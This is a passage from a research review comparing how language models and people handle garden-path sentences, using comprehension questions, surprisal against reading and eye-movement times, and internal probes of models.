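A question like "Did the man hunt the deer?" can itself suggest the wrong reading. Two other tests in the same study avoid this problem.

In the paraphrasing test, models split each sentence in two, turning the deer sentence into "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A program marked the result wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted". Nearly all models scored above 90% on the reversed sentences, and every model did worse on the garden-path sentences.

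Those high scores contrast with the answers to questions. GPT-4o got only 12.1% of the questions right for the reversed "hunt the deer" sentences. Models could evidently separate the two clauses and still answer that the man hunted the deer, which points to inference, not misreading. (Splitting a reversed sentence is easy, though, since "while" marks the boundary.)

A model's answers also helped to predict its paraphrases. When comparing a sentence that a model split correctly with one that it split incorrectly, the model had given "no" a higher probability for the correctly split sentence about 70% of the time, on average. This prediction seems moderate, since chance would give 50%, though Amouyal and colleagues call it strong.

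The researchers also had DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, illustrate the sentences, and sorted the pictures by hand. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the main clause correctly but also showed the wrong reading, for example a picture of the boy washing the barking dog.

| | Garden path | Clauses reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the deer | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Hunt the child | 40.0 | 17.8 |
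| Wash the dog | 75.0 | 20.8 |

The first row is weak evidence about misreading, because a picture of a hunter and a running deer almost inevitably suggests that the man is hunting the deer. For "wash the dog", the garden path made the error more than three times as common. This agrees with the question results, and a preference for answering "yes" or "no" can't explain it.

### Seven kinds of sentence

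In October 2025, Amouyal and colleagues released a larger study, which they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It covers 31 models and seven kinds of sentence: the four types of garden path, center embedding at depth 2, interference sentences, and depth-charge sentences. Interference sentences, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", contain two similar nouns that readers may confuse. Depth-charge sentences, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", contain several negations. Taken literally, this example means people can ignore every head injury, but most readers think it means the opposite.

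Amouyal and colleagues paired each difficult sentence with an easier baseline that has the same meaning. The baseline for "The chef hired last month worked overtime" begins "The chef which was hired last month". Human participants followed the same procedure as in the first study.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GPT-5's scores are from runs at low reasoning effort, except in the last column, which adds the published gains from high effort to the low-effort scores.

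| Type | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, baseline sentences | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| Noun/verb | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| NP/S | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| Reduced relative | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| **Garden-path average** | 25.8 | 46.8 | 64.5 | 88.5 |
| Center embedding | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| Interference | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Depth charge | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
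| **Average of the other three** | 32.4 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 93.0 |

At low effort, GPT-5 scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the others, while people found both groups about equally hard. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the two groups make different demands, but they have not tested this. Center embedding and interference would strain working memory, which they think is larger in models than in people, while garden-path sentences would require a reader to discard an interpretation rather than hold more in memory.

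The baseline sentences, which have no garden path, only partly fit the conjecture. On subject/object sentences, GPT-5 did slightly worse without the garden path (27% correct) than with it (32%). "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" doesn't invite a misreading, so GPT-5 must have inferred that the man was hunting the deer. GPT-5 also got only 53% right on the NP/S baselines, where a policeman sees *that* the lights were off and the expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is no. Across the four types, GPT-5 was wrong 53% of the time with a garden path and 36% of the time without one.

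The other two types are better evidence for the conjecture. Removing the garden path raised GPT-5's accuracy by 35 points on noun/verb sentences and 33 points on reduced relatives. In both types, the baseline sentences give readers little reason to infer the misreading. For example, nothing in "The complex housed married soldiers" suggests that there are complex houses.

The baselines for the center-embedded sentences are right-branching, as in "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B scored 26% on the nested versions and 78% on the baselines, Qwen 3 4B scored 55% and 89%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90% and 88%. Nesting itself was the obstacle for the small models, but at depth 2 it made little difference for the strong ones, at least for questions about the innermost verb.

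### More reasoning

High effort raised GPT-5's accuracy by 55 points on subject/object sentences, 36 on noun/verb sentences, 47 on NP/S sentences and 29 on reduced relatives. Its garden-path average rose to 88.5%, 4.5 points below its average on the other sentences. Amouyal and colleagues report 88.9% over all seven kinds, slightly less than the roughly 90% that these scores imply. The 47-point gap in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to GPT-5 at low effort. If garden-path sentences require a model to discard a reading, GPT-5 could usually do so when it reasoned for longer.

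The reason for the improvement is less clear. The largest gain came on subject/object sentences, where the garden path had not been the main problem. GPT-5 may have interpreted the question more strictly at high effort, answering "no" because the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted. It may also have recognized some of the sentences, since psychologists have discussed the one about the deer for more than twenty years. The reasoning texts might show why the answers improved, but the paper doesn't analyze them.

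Weaker models often lost accuracy when they reasoned. The table gives averages over the four garden-path types, again calculated from the published gains and losses. "Less" means no reasoning for the Qwen and DeepSeek models and low effort for OpenAI's.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 45.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 25.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35.3 | 33.8 |
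| Qwen 3 32B | 25.5 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 39.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 42.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| o4-mini | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 66.5 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 88.5 |

The three models with the largest losses started with scores between 39% and 45%. Scores in that range may come from splitting probability between the two answers. Reasoning usually ends in a definite answer, so a model that gave "no" a 40% probability before reasoning could give it a probability near zero afterward without understanding the sentence any less.

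On subject/object sentences, five of the six Qwen models scored 5% or less with reasoning. Most of them had no general preference for "yes", since all except the smallest scored 100% on the interference questions, where the sample answer is also "no". They seem to have reasoned that the man hunted the deer, as most people do.

### Comparing models with people

The researchers ranked the seven kinds of sentence by difficulty for people and for each model. The two rankings generally became more similar as the open models got larger. o4-mini matched people most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.929, where 1 would mean the same order. Its low-effort ranking differs from the human one only by two swaps of adjacent sentence kinds. But with only seven kinds of sentence and 31 models to choose the best match from, luck may have contributed. Despite the similar rankings, o4-mini's scores ranged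 from 28% to 99%, while people's ranged only from 13.3% to 41.7%.

Amouyal and colleagues also checked whether models, like people, do worse on difficult sentences than on their baselines. They found this mostly in models of moderate strength, because weak models fail on both and strong models succeed on both. This explanation fits the center-embedding results well but not the subject/object results, where GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 90B reversed the human pattern but scored only 20% to 32% on either version.

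On average, the models' scores were closer to people's on garden-path sentences (a difference of 17 points) than on the other kinds (35 points). But a model can score close to people without reading as they do. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored between 30% and 35% on every type of garden path and 35% on the interference questions, but 80% on the depth-charge questions, where the sample answer is "yes". A model that answers "yes" about two-thirds of the time regardless of the sentence would get nearly the same scores.

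Different reading conditions make it hard to say whether people or models are better at this task. People couldn't look back at the sentence, while the models' input included both the sentence and the question. GPT-5 at low effort scored 32% on subject/object sentences, and people scored 13.3%. But Amouyal and colleagues list a score of 56.0% for the students in 2001 on plausible garden-path sentences, and suspect that those students did better because they read many sentences and got used to the task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 87% on sentences that partly overlap with theirs. A fair comparison would let people reread the sentence and take as long as they liked.

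### A bias toward "no"

The sample questions for all four garden-path types have the answer "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 100%, so a model that favors that answer could score well even if it misreads the sentences. This might explain why the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 11B averaged 65.7% on garden-path sentences, well above the 90B model's 33.3% and GPT-5's 46.8% at low effort.

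OLMo shows how large the effect can be. After training on 8 billion tokens, the 7B version scored between 64.9% and 66.5% in all six conditions of the earlier study. That is nearly as good as o1-preview on the "hunt the deer" garden paths, but the model barely distinguished deer from children or one clause order from the other. After 111 billion tokens, it scored between 7.4% and 7.8% in all six. Its preferred answer had probably changed, since its ability to read the sentences is very unlikely to have collapsed in between.

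Llama 11B scored only 33% on the depth-charge questions and 34% on their baselines, such as "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored". The correct answer to these questions is "yes", so the model may lean toward "no". However, common sense also favors "no" here, because nobody should ignore a head injury. A lean toward "no" also can't fully explain the model's results, since it scored 79% on reduced relatives and 93% on their baselines, where the correct answer is also "yes".

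The earlier study shows where Llama 11B gets its advantage over the 90B model. These are the scores of the two instruction-tuned versions, first on the garden-path sentences and then on the same sentences with the clauses reversed.

| Model | Hunt the deer | Hunt the child | Wash the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 79.7 / 91.8 | 67.6 / 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 37.8 / 24.2 | 79.0 / 89.2 | 69.3 / 88.3 |

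The models score about the same except on "hunt the deer", where the sentence leaves the answer open and the wrong reading is plausible. On that item, the larger model trails the smaller one by more when the clauses are reversed than when they form a garden path. This suggests that the larger model is more willing to infer what the man hunted, not that it is worse at reading garden-path sentences. The smaller model may infer less, or it may lean toward answering "no", and we can't tell which from these scores.

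Question format also affects models' answers about other kinds of text. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts, either offering two neutral options or asking for yes or no. In English, the yes-or-no wording produced 31% to 203% more answers on the "no" side. Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means, but the published counts don't quite support this. When asked whether they *disagreed* with a statement, all five models chose "no" less often than they had chosen the equivalent neutral option. They may have leaned toward rejecting the statement, which would also make them more likely to answer "no" to "Did the man hunt the deer?"

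People, by contrast, tend to agree with survey questions regardless of their content. Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for this tendency, so the human scores on garden-path sentences may be somewhat too low.

### Fairer questions

An easy remedy is to ask as many questions with the answer "yes" as with the answer "no". Emura and Sugawara did this in their study of plausibility and found that the results depended on the right answer. Having to do arithmetic widened the plausibility gap in all seven models when the answer was "yes", but only in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini when it was "no".

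Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, balanced their garden-path questions in the same way. The small model Pythia, which often gave the same answer to everything, scored exactly 50%. Gemma 2 2B scored 83.3% on NP/S sentences and 70.9% on subject/object sentences. But Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma's answers depended mostly on internal features that promote "yes" or "no" in general, and very little on its analysis of the sentence.

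Gemma averaged 70.9%, so even if it got every "yes" question right, it must have got at least 41.8% of the "no" questions right. In the first study by Amouyal and colleagues, the same model scored about 7% on garden-path sentences, with both "hunt" and "wash". The two studies used different sentences and prompts, and probably different scoring. Hanna and Mueller counted the model as right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If Amouyal and colleagues averaged the raw probability of "no", a model that gave most of its probability to other words would get a low score even if it understood the sentences.

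Another remedy is to compare the same sentence with and without a comma. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) did this with the sentences from 2001 and open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" much more often when the comma was missing. The difference was larger for longer phrases such as "the deer that was brown and graceful", as it is for people. A fixed preference for one answer or a guess about what hunters do would affect both versions equally, so the garden path is the best explanation for the difference.

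Ding also measured how strongly the abandoned reading influenced the models' later predictions. In the ten models that answered the control questions correctly, sentences with more wrong "yes" answers did not tend to show a stronger influence (correlations between −0.30 and 0.15). Both measures were reliable, so they seem to capture different effects of the same sentence.

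## Comparing model predictions with human reading times

Reading times can show where in a sentence a reader had trouble, which comprehension questions can't do because they come after the sentence ends. People slow down at "ran" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and according to one theory, the whole delay occurs because the word is unexpected. Researchers can test this theory with the probabilities that language models assign to words.

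### Surprisal theory

John Hale proposed in 2001 that readers spend more time on a word the higher its surprisal, and Roger Levy developed the idea in 2008. In the usual version, the relation is linear, so each extra bit of surprisal should add the same number of milliseconds whether the sentence is easy or difficult.

Hale pictured a reader who keeps every structure that fits the words so far and gives each one a probability. A new word rules some structures out, and its surprisal measures how much of the probability they held. Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer", structures in which the man hunts the deer hold 99% of the probability, and structures in which "the deer" starts a new clause hold 1%. "Ran" rules out the first group, which costs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If "ran" follows one time in 16 in the second group, that adds 4 bits, for a total of 10.6. (These numbers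 are invented.)

Levy showed, without assuming a particular grammar, that surprisal also equals how much the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure change. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that this lets researchers test the theory with models that predict only words.

In older two-stage theories, the reader follows one or a few structures and needs extra time for reanalysis when none of them fits the next word. Surprisal theory has no second stage. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, grant that a single-mechanism theory is preferable if it fits the data. To fit the data, it has to explain both why reading slows and by how much.

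### Turning bits into milliseconds

Psychologists traditionally estimated a word's probability by asking people to continue a sentence and counting how many chose that word. Hardly anyone would choose "ran" after "the deer" here, so measuring its probability could take millions of participants. With a language model, the test takes five steps.

1. People read ordinary sentences, garden-path sentences and unambiguous versions of the garden-path sentences, while a computer records the time they spend on each word.
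2. A language model supplies the surprisal of every word.
3. The researchers use the ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit adds. They allow for the word's length, frequency and position, and for the words just before it, since delays often show up a word or two late.
4. They multiply this rate by the difference in surprisal between the garden-path sentence and its unambiguous version.
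5. They compare the result with the slowdown they recorded.

Because the rate is estimated from ordinary sentences, nobody can adjust it to fit the garden-path data. Van Schijndel and Linzen give an example using a rate of 4 ms per bit of surprisal, from a 2013 study, and a slowdown of 70 ms on subject/object sentences, from a 2003 study. For the theory to explain that slowdown, the disambiguating word would need 17.5 more bits of surprisal in the garden-path version than in the unambiguous one, which would make it about 185,000 times less probable.

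In 2018, van Schijndel and Linzen first tried using surprisal from language models to predict how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. Their 2021 paper compared predictions from LSTMs with self-paced reading times from 224 people for two types of garden path and 73 people for the third. Readers slowed by 15 ms on NP/S sentences, 22 ms on reduced relatives and 28 ms on subject/object sentences. Surprisal predicted a slowdown for all three types but underestimated its size. It also predicted a larger slowdown for NP/S sentences than for subject/object sentences, the reverse of the human order.

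A word can be improbable because its grammatical role is unexpected or because the word itself is rare. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) tests whether readers give more weight to grammar than language models do. Giving grammatical improbability more weight brought the predictions closer to human reading times, but the predictions were still far too small.

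#### Two thousand readers

In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 people, an LSTM and the smallest GPT-2. People usually slowed most on the word after the disambiguating one. The delay on that word was 202 ms for reduced relatives, 150 ms for subject/object sentences and 64 ms for NP/S sentences. GPT-2's surprisal predicted a delay of 7 ms for reduced relatives. The predictions were closest for NP/S sentences, but the actual delay was still ten times the predicted one.

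The models also failed to rank the three types, predicting similar delays for all of them. Within a type, surprisal explained at most about half of the consistent differences between sentences.

Doubling the conversion rate from surprisal to reading time would still leave the predicted delay far too short. The rate estimated from ordinary sentences was low. For GPT-2, it was about 1.1 ms per bit on the word itself and the same again on the next word, and surprisal added little to what word length and frequency already explained. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) summarizes the gap for reduced relatives in round numbers: 4 extra bits at 2 ms each gives 8 ms, while the real delay is more than 300 ms over three words. At 4 ms per bit, the prediction would still be only 16 ms.

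The human slowdown also varies between datasets. On subject/object sentences, it was 28 ms in the 2021 data and 150 ms in the data from Huang and colleagues, who suggest that their readers had less chance to get used to the construction because each saw only four garden-path sentences of each type.

### Larger models and the fit to reading times

In early studies of ordinary text, models that predicted the next word more accurately also matched human reading times more closely. This relationship reversed from about 2022, so models newer than GPT-2 may not match readers better. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler showed in 2023 that larger transformers fit reading times worse than smaller ones.

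Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that newer models predict text much better than people can, partly because of what the models memorized in training. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace will give "Tupelo" a high probability where many readers would not expect it. Proper names are much more predictable to large models than to readers, and the mismatch grows with model size.

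Models also have better access to earlier text than human readers do. When a passage appears a second time, a transformer may give the words in it probabilities close to 1, but human readers speed up less than they would if they remembered every word.

Nested clauses show the same mismatch. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", which has depth 2, readers slow down at "ate", where they have to find its subject among three nouns. Language models' probabilities don't predict this slowdown. A model's predictions come closer to human reading times when it is made to rely less on common words that a reader would probably forget. This suggests that readers struggle partly because they lose track of earlier words. Ordinary surprisal doesn't account for this because it is calculated from all the earlier words in the sentence.

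Oh and Linzen suspect that good memory also lets models keep track of several possible structures for a garden-path sentence, which makes the disambiguating word less surprising. More recent experiments tested that idea directly, along with the theory's broader claim about delays.

### What the eyes do at the disambiguating word

Self-paced reading has a weakness as a test of surprisal. In the 2024 experiment, each word turned back into dashes when the reader pressed the key for the next one. Readers couldn't reread earlier words, so the time before a key press could include both recognizing the word and trying to repair the sentence from memory.

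In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (August 2026) separated prediction from structural difficulty by tracking people's eyes as they read whole sentences. They analyzed data from 368 native English speakers, who each read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 test sentences covering six constructions.

| Construction | Harder version | Comparison |
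|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | The suspect sent the file deserves … | The suspect who was sent the file deserves … |
| Subject/object | Because the suspect changed the file deserves … | Because the suspect changed, the file deserves … |
| NP/S | The suspect showed the file deserves … | The suspect showed that the file deserves … |
| Relative clause | The bus driver who the kids followed … | The bus driver who followed the kids … |
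| Attachment | the chauffeur of the CEOs who is reckless | the chauffeur of the CEO who is reckless |
| Agreement error | the schedules deserves | the schedule deserves |

In the attachment example, "is" shows that the chauffeur is reckless. In the comparison sentence, either the chauffeur or the CEO could be reckless.

Four measures describe what happens when a reader's eyes first land on a word.

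| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Time on the word during the first visit, if the eyes then move on to a later word |
| Regressions out | Share of first visits that end with the eyes jumping back to an earlier word |
| Regressive gaze duration | Time on the word during the first visit, if the eyes then jump back |
| Regressive go-past time | The same time plus all rereading until the eyes get past the word |

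The team obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from a wide range of models, including GPT-2, LSTMs, and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters at different stages of training. As in the earlier studies, it used the ordinary sentences to estimate the effect of one bit of surprisal on each measure, then applied that rate to the test sentences.

#### Moving on and going back

This table averages the three types of garden path. It shows how much each measure rose compared with the unambiguous sentences, and the prediction from the model that came closest.

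| Measure | People, disambiguating word | Best model | People, next word | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Regressions out | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Regressive gaze duration | 51 ms | 6 ms | | |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers continued past the disambiguating word in a garden-path sentence, GPT-2's surprisal predicted most of the delay. But readers were about twice as likely to jump back from that word as from the same word in an unambiguous sentence, and when they did, they spent far longer rereading than any model predicted.

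The agreement on forward reading is imprecise because the human estimate of 17 ms has a 95% credible interval of 6 to 27 ms. Predictions well above or below the model's 12 ms would also have fit. In reduced relatives, people slowed by 33 ms on the word after the disambiguating one, while GPT-2 predicted 11 ms.

Sorting the trials by readers' next eye movement also affects what the result can show. Readers who moved on may already have been following the right structure, or may not yet have noticed a problem. Surprisal might fit those trials because they contain few real garden paths. Timkey and colleagues lean toward a similar explanation, in which the large slowdown occurs only when a reader fails to fit the word into the sentence.

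The experiment uses probabilities from language models to test a theory of human reading. It doesn't measure whether the models understand the sentences. A model that predicts only 29 ms of extra reading time may have analyzed the sentence correctly, or it may give a wrong answer about who hunted what.

#### Relative clauses

The relative-clause sentences have one level of nesting. In the harder version, the inner clause's subject comes before its verb ("who the kids followed"), while in the easier version the verb comes right after "who" ("who followed the kids").

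At "the", forward reading took 17 ms longer in the harder version, and GPT-2 predicted 14 ms. Readers jumped back to earlier words 109% more often at "the" and 154% more often at "kids", but the largest increases any model predicted were 36% and 24%. Rereading took 102 ms longer at "kids", with an uncertainty range that overlapped with one LSTM's prediction of 37 ms. At "the", every model predicted the wrong direction of change in rereading time.

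At "followed", readers jumped back 23% less often in the harder version. The models predicted a decrease, but so did a calculation based only on word length, frequency and position, so this result isn't evidence for surprisal. It is also hard for memory theories to explain, since Gibson's theory predicts the main difficulty at this verb, where the reader has to connect it to "the bus driver". Readers looked back earlier, when they found a new subject instead of the verb they probably expected. Surprisal theory therefore predicts roughly where readers have difficulty, but is wrong about how much.

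#### Bits that no model supplied

How surprising would the disambiguating word have to be for the theory to work? Timkey and colleagues took the most generous rate they could justify for rereading, 12.4 ms per bit. To reach even 419 ms, which they give as the low end of the human effect at the next word, they would need a difference of about 34 bits. The word would have to be some 17 billion times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in its control. (Elsewhere the paper gives the low end as 441 ms, which would require about 36 bits.)

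In the model with that rate, the highest surprisal of any word in the test materials was 25 bits. If a disambiguating word had that surprisal in the garden-path sentence and were perfectly predictable in the other version, the theory would predict a slowdown of only 310 ms, which is still too little.

This calculation assumes that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. Very surprising words may add disproportionately more, in which case a curve would fit better than a straight line. To check, the researchers compared disambiguating words with words of similar surprisal and position in ordinary sentences. For GPT-2 surprisals between 12 and 15 bits, go-past time at the next word averaged 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences.

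No monotonic function (one where reading time never falls as surprisal rises) can fit both figures. A curve steep enough to fit the garden-path sentences would greatly overpredict rereading in the ordinary sentences. The other model families gave similar results, and differences in word length and frequency didn't explain the gap.

### Defenses of surprisal theory

All these tests depend on models' probabilities, so a model whose expectations matched those of human readers might still succeed. Timkey and colleagues argue against this because the same failure appeared in every kind of model they tried, and because the good fit to forward reading suggests the models' expectations are already close to human ones. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted even smaller garden-path effects, so making models larger is unlikely to help.

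#### Training a model to be surprised

Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences from the 2024 experiment until its surprisal matched people's self-paced reading times. They then tested it on held-out sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at and after the point of disambiguation.

This table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 accounted for at the word after the disambiguating one.

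| Type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| Subject/object | 15% | 73% |

Training on one type of garden-path sentence also improved predictions for the others. A model trained only on reduced relatives predicted a slowdown of 51.5 ms on NP/S sentences, up from 9.6 ms. Training on all three types also improved the match with reading times for ordinary stories and news, though it made the models somewhat worse at predicting text.

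When Yoshida and colleagues trained models on the difference between "that the senator attacked" and "that attacked the senator", the best model captured only 22% of the human slowdown at the verb, and the models' fit to ordinary text mostly got worse. They see this as a sign that the garden-path result reflects more than an ability to imitate any reading pattern.

The result refutes the claim that no language model's surprisal could produce garden-path delays of roughly the right size. It is much weaker evidence that surprisal causes those delays in people, because the model was trained on human reading times and may have learned where readers slow down instead of what they expect. Yoshida and colleagues recognize that if researchers may train a model in any way they like, perhaps no reading data could refute the theory. They propose either limiting how researchers may obtain the probabilities,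 for example by using only as much text as a person encounters, or requiring evidence that readers' brains represent the competing structures.

Eye movements would be a harder test for the retrained models. GPT-2 already comes close to predicting the small delay that occurs when readers move on without rereading. If retraining makes the disambiguating word several times more surprising, the model may well overestimate that delay, even if its predictions for rereading improve.

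#### Limiting memory

Another defense is that models may keep track of more possible sentence structures at once than people do. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with recurrent networks that build explicit sentence structures as they predict words, which let them vary the maximum number of structures kept at each word from 1 to 1,000.

Keeping fewer structures generally made the predicted slowdown larger, with the largest effects at small to intermediate numbers. But a network that kept only one structure predicted the smallest slowdown, because its structures were so poor that the disambiguating word was equally unlikely in both versions of the sentence. Every prediction fell far short of the human delay, even when the researchers removed all structures consistent with the correct reading.

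In that last condition, the disambiguating word had no grammatical place in the sentence, yet the network still assigned it too high a probability. A defender could blame the network and argue that a person would find the word almost impossible there. The agreement errors in the 2024 experiment count against this reply. No reanalysis can make "the doctors stops" grammatical, but readers slowed by only 57 ms, compared with 202 ms for reduced relatives. They may have dismissed the error as a typo, so the comparison isn't decisive.

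The eye-movement study also included models that randomly forget some earlier words, but these did no better with garden-path sentences. Huang and colleagues had expected forgetting to make the predictions worse, since a reader with a hazy memory of "When the little girl attacked the lamb remained" could imagine a comma after "attacked" and read on without difficulty.

#### Reading surprisal from earlier layers

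A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before, and normally predicts the next word from the last layer. Researchers can also extract a prediction from an earlier layer. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and others found in 2025 that surprisal from early layers often matches ordinary reading better than surprisal from the last layer.

This advantage disappears in garden-path sentences. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with up to 66 billion parameters. Early layers assigned nearly the same surprisal to the disambiguating word in a garden-path sentence as in its unambiguous version. In "The girl fed the lamb remained", they may have responded mainly to "the lamb remained", which is grammatical on its own. Later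 layers came closer to the human slowdown, but every layer in every model underestimated it.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people usually read in a shallow way that resembles a model's early layers, and switch to deeper processing when a sentence is difficult. Timkey and colleagues expect early layers to improve the fit to forward reading but not to close the gap in rereading.

#### What rereading measures

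The extra reading time still needs an explanation, and reanalysis is the obvious candidate. Paape (2026) built a statistical model that separately estimates the chance of being misled, how much being misled slows reading, and how much reanalysis slows it. The model also allows for inattentive reading. It predicted human reading and answers better than a model based on GPT-2's surprisal. This fits the idea that a garden path disrupts reading considerably on some occasions and hardly at all on others.

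But readers may look back without correcting their misreading. *Retracing the garden-path* (2024) found no support for the view that people reread strategically to find the source of the error. It proposes that rereading is more often "confirmatory" than "revisionary", meaning that readers more often check the interpretation they already have than revise it. This would help explain why so many of the students in 2001 still thought the man had hunted the deer. The eye-movement results are strong evidence of difficulty beyond what surprisal from current models predicts, but they don't show that readers spend the extra time building the correct structure.

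### How hard is text written by models?

The same research on reading suggests that some text written by language models may be hard to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald counted how often chats, coding sessions and essays contained features that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty. They tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, along with five small open ones.

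Several of the features concern grammar, including dependency length and relative clauses with their own subject and no "that", as in "a first name he'd never hear anyone use". The study also counted stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), rare word combinations, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail".

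All nine recent models used rare word combinations and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than human writers did. In conversation, most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". The human baseline for conversation was film and television subtitles, which are an odd comparison for a chatbot's explanations.

A second comparison avoids that problem. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the features became less common, especially in chats and coding sessions, so the models had often chosen the harder of two ways to say something. Machine translation favors common wording, which could produce some of this drop in any text. But text from the small Llama models changed much less than text from the recent models, so translation can't explain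 the whole effect.

The recent models also used fewer relative clauses with "that" than the translations did. They seem to leave out optional words, and Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards short answers whether or not they are easy to read. To test part of this idea, the researchers trained a small Qwen model to describe events in English, with a penalty for length. The model learned to leave out "that" almost every time, and did the same in constructions it wasn't trained on. Its preference for brevity spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when the researchers let the model drift freely from its original behavior. The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but not that it caused the style of Claude or GPT.

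The trend is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficulty.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Clark and colleagues, 2026) estimated reading times from the properties of the text, without timing any readers. It predicted more time per word for model-written text than for human text, even though the model-written text had 6.5% lower average surprisal. The models used longer and less common words, but in contexts that made them easy to predict. This needn't conflict with the rare combinations in the other study, which judged each word from only the one or two words before it. Timing people as they read both kinds of text would show whether the extra difficulty is real. Counting garden paths would also be useful, since the optional "that" is the word researchers add to NP/S sentences to prevent a misreading.

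## What happens inside the models

A model that answers "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" may have misread the sentence, made a sensible guess about hunters or favored the word "yes". Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone, but they can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, change some of them and run the model again.

### Three methods

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read grammatical structure from a model's internal activity. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published the best-known one in 2019, and Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, explains how it works. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every word. The probe multiplies the difference between two words' lists by a matrix, B, and measures the squared length of the result:

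distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists for words i and j. Training adjusts B until the distances match the number of links between the words in the sentence's dependency diagram. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", "cat" is one link from "meowed" despite the four words between them, while "chased", the word right before "meowed", is two links away from it.

Kennedy used such probes on pairs like "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". The two sentences have the same dependency diagram, but many linguists think that "wanted" takes a larger clause. In BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, the measured distances between content words were longer with verbs like "wanted", although nobody had trained the probes to make that distinction. Kennedy concludes that the models represent this extra structure. But the two groups of verbs also differ in meaning,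 and the probes may have detected that difference.

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains some information, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be there in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

Interventions can show which components affect a model's output. Researchers switch off a component, or replace its activity with its activity from another sentence, and see whether the output changes. Suppose they copy a component's activity from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet", and the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". That component must influence the choice of verb, at least in sentences like these.

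An intervention that has little or no effect is harder to interpret. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) looked for circuits, groups of components that do a job together. Switching off any one of the circuits it found for subject-verb agreement barely lowered accuracy, possibly because several circuits work out the subject's number independently and the others make up for the missing one.

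Researchers can also have a model continue an unfinished sentence many times and count how many continuations fit each reading. This shows which reading the model favors, but not why, and it works only when the two readings require visibly different continuations.

### Which features favor each reading

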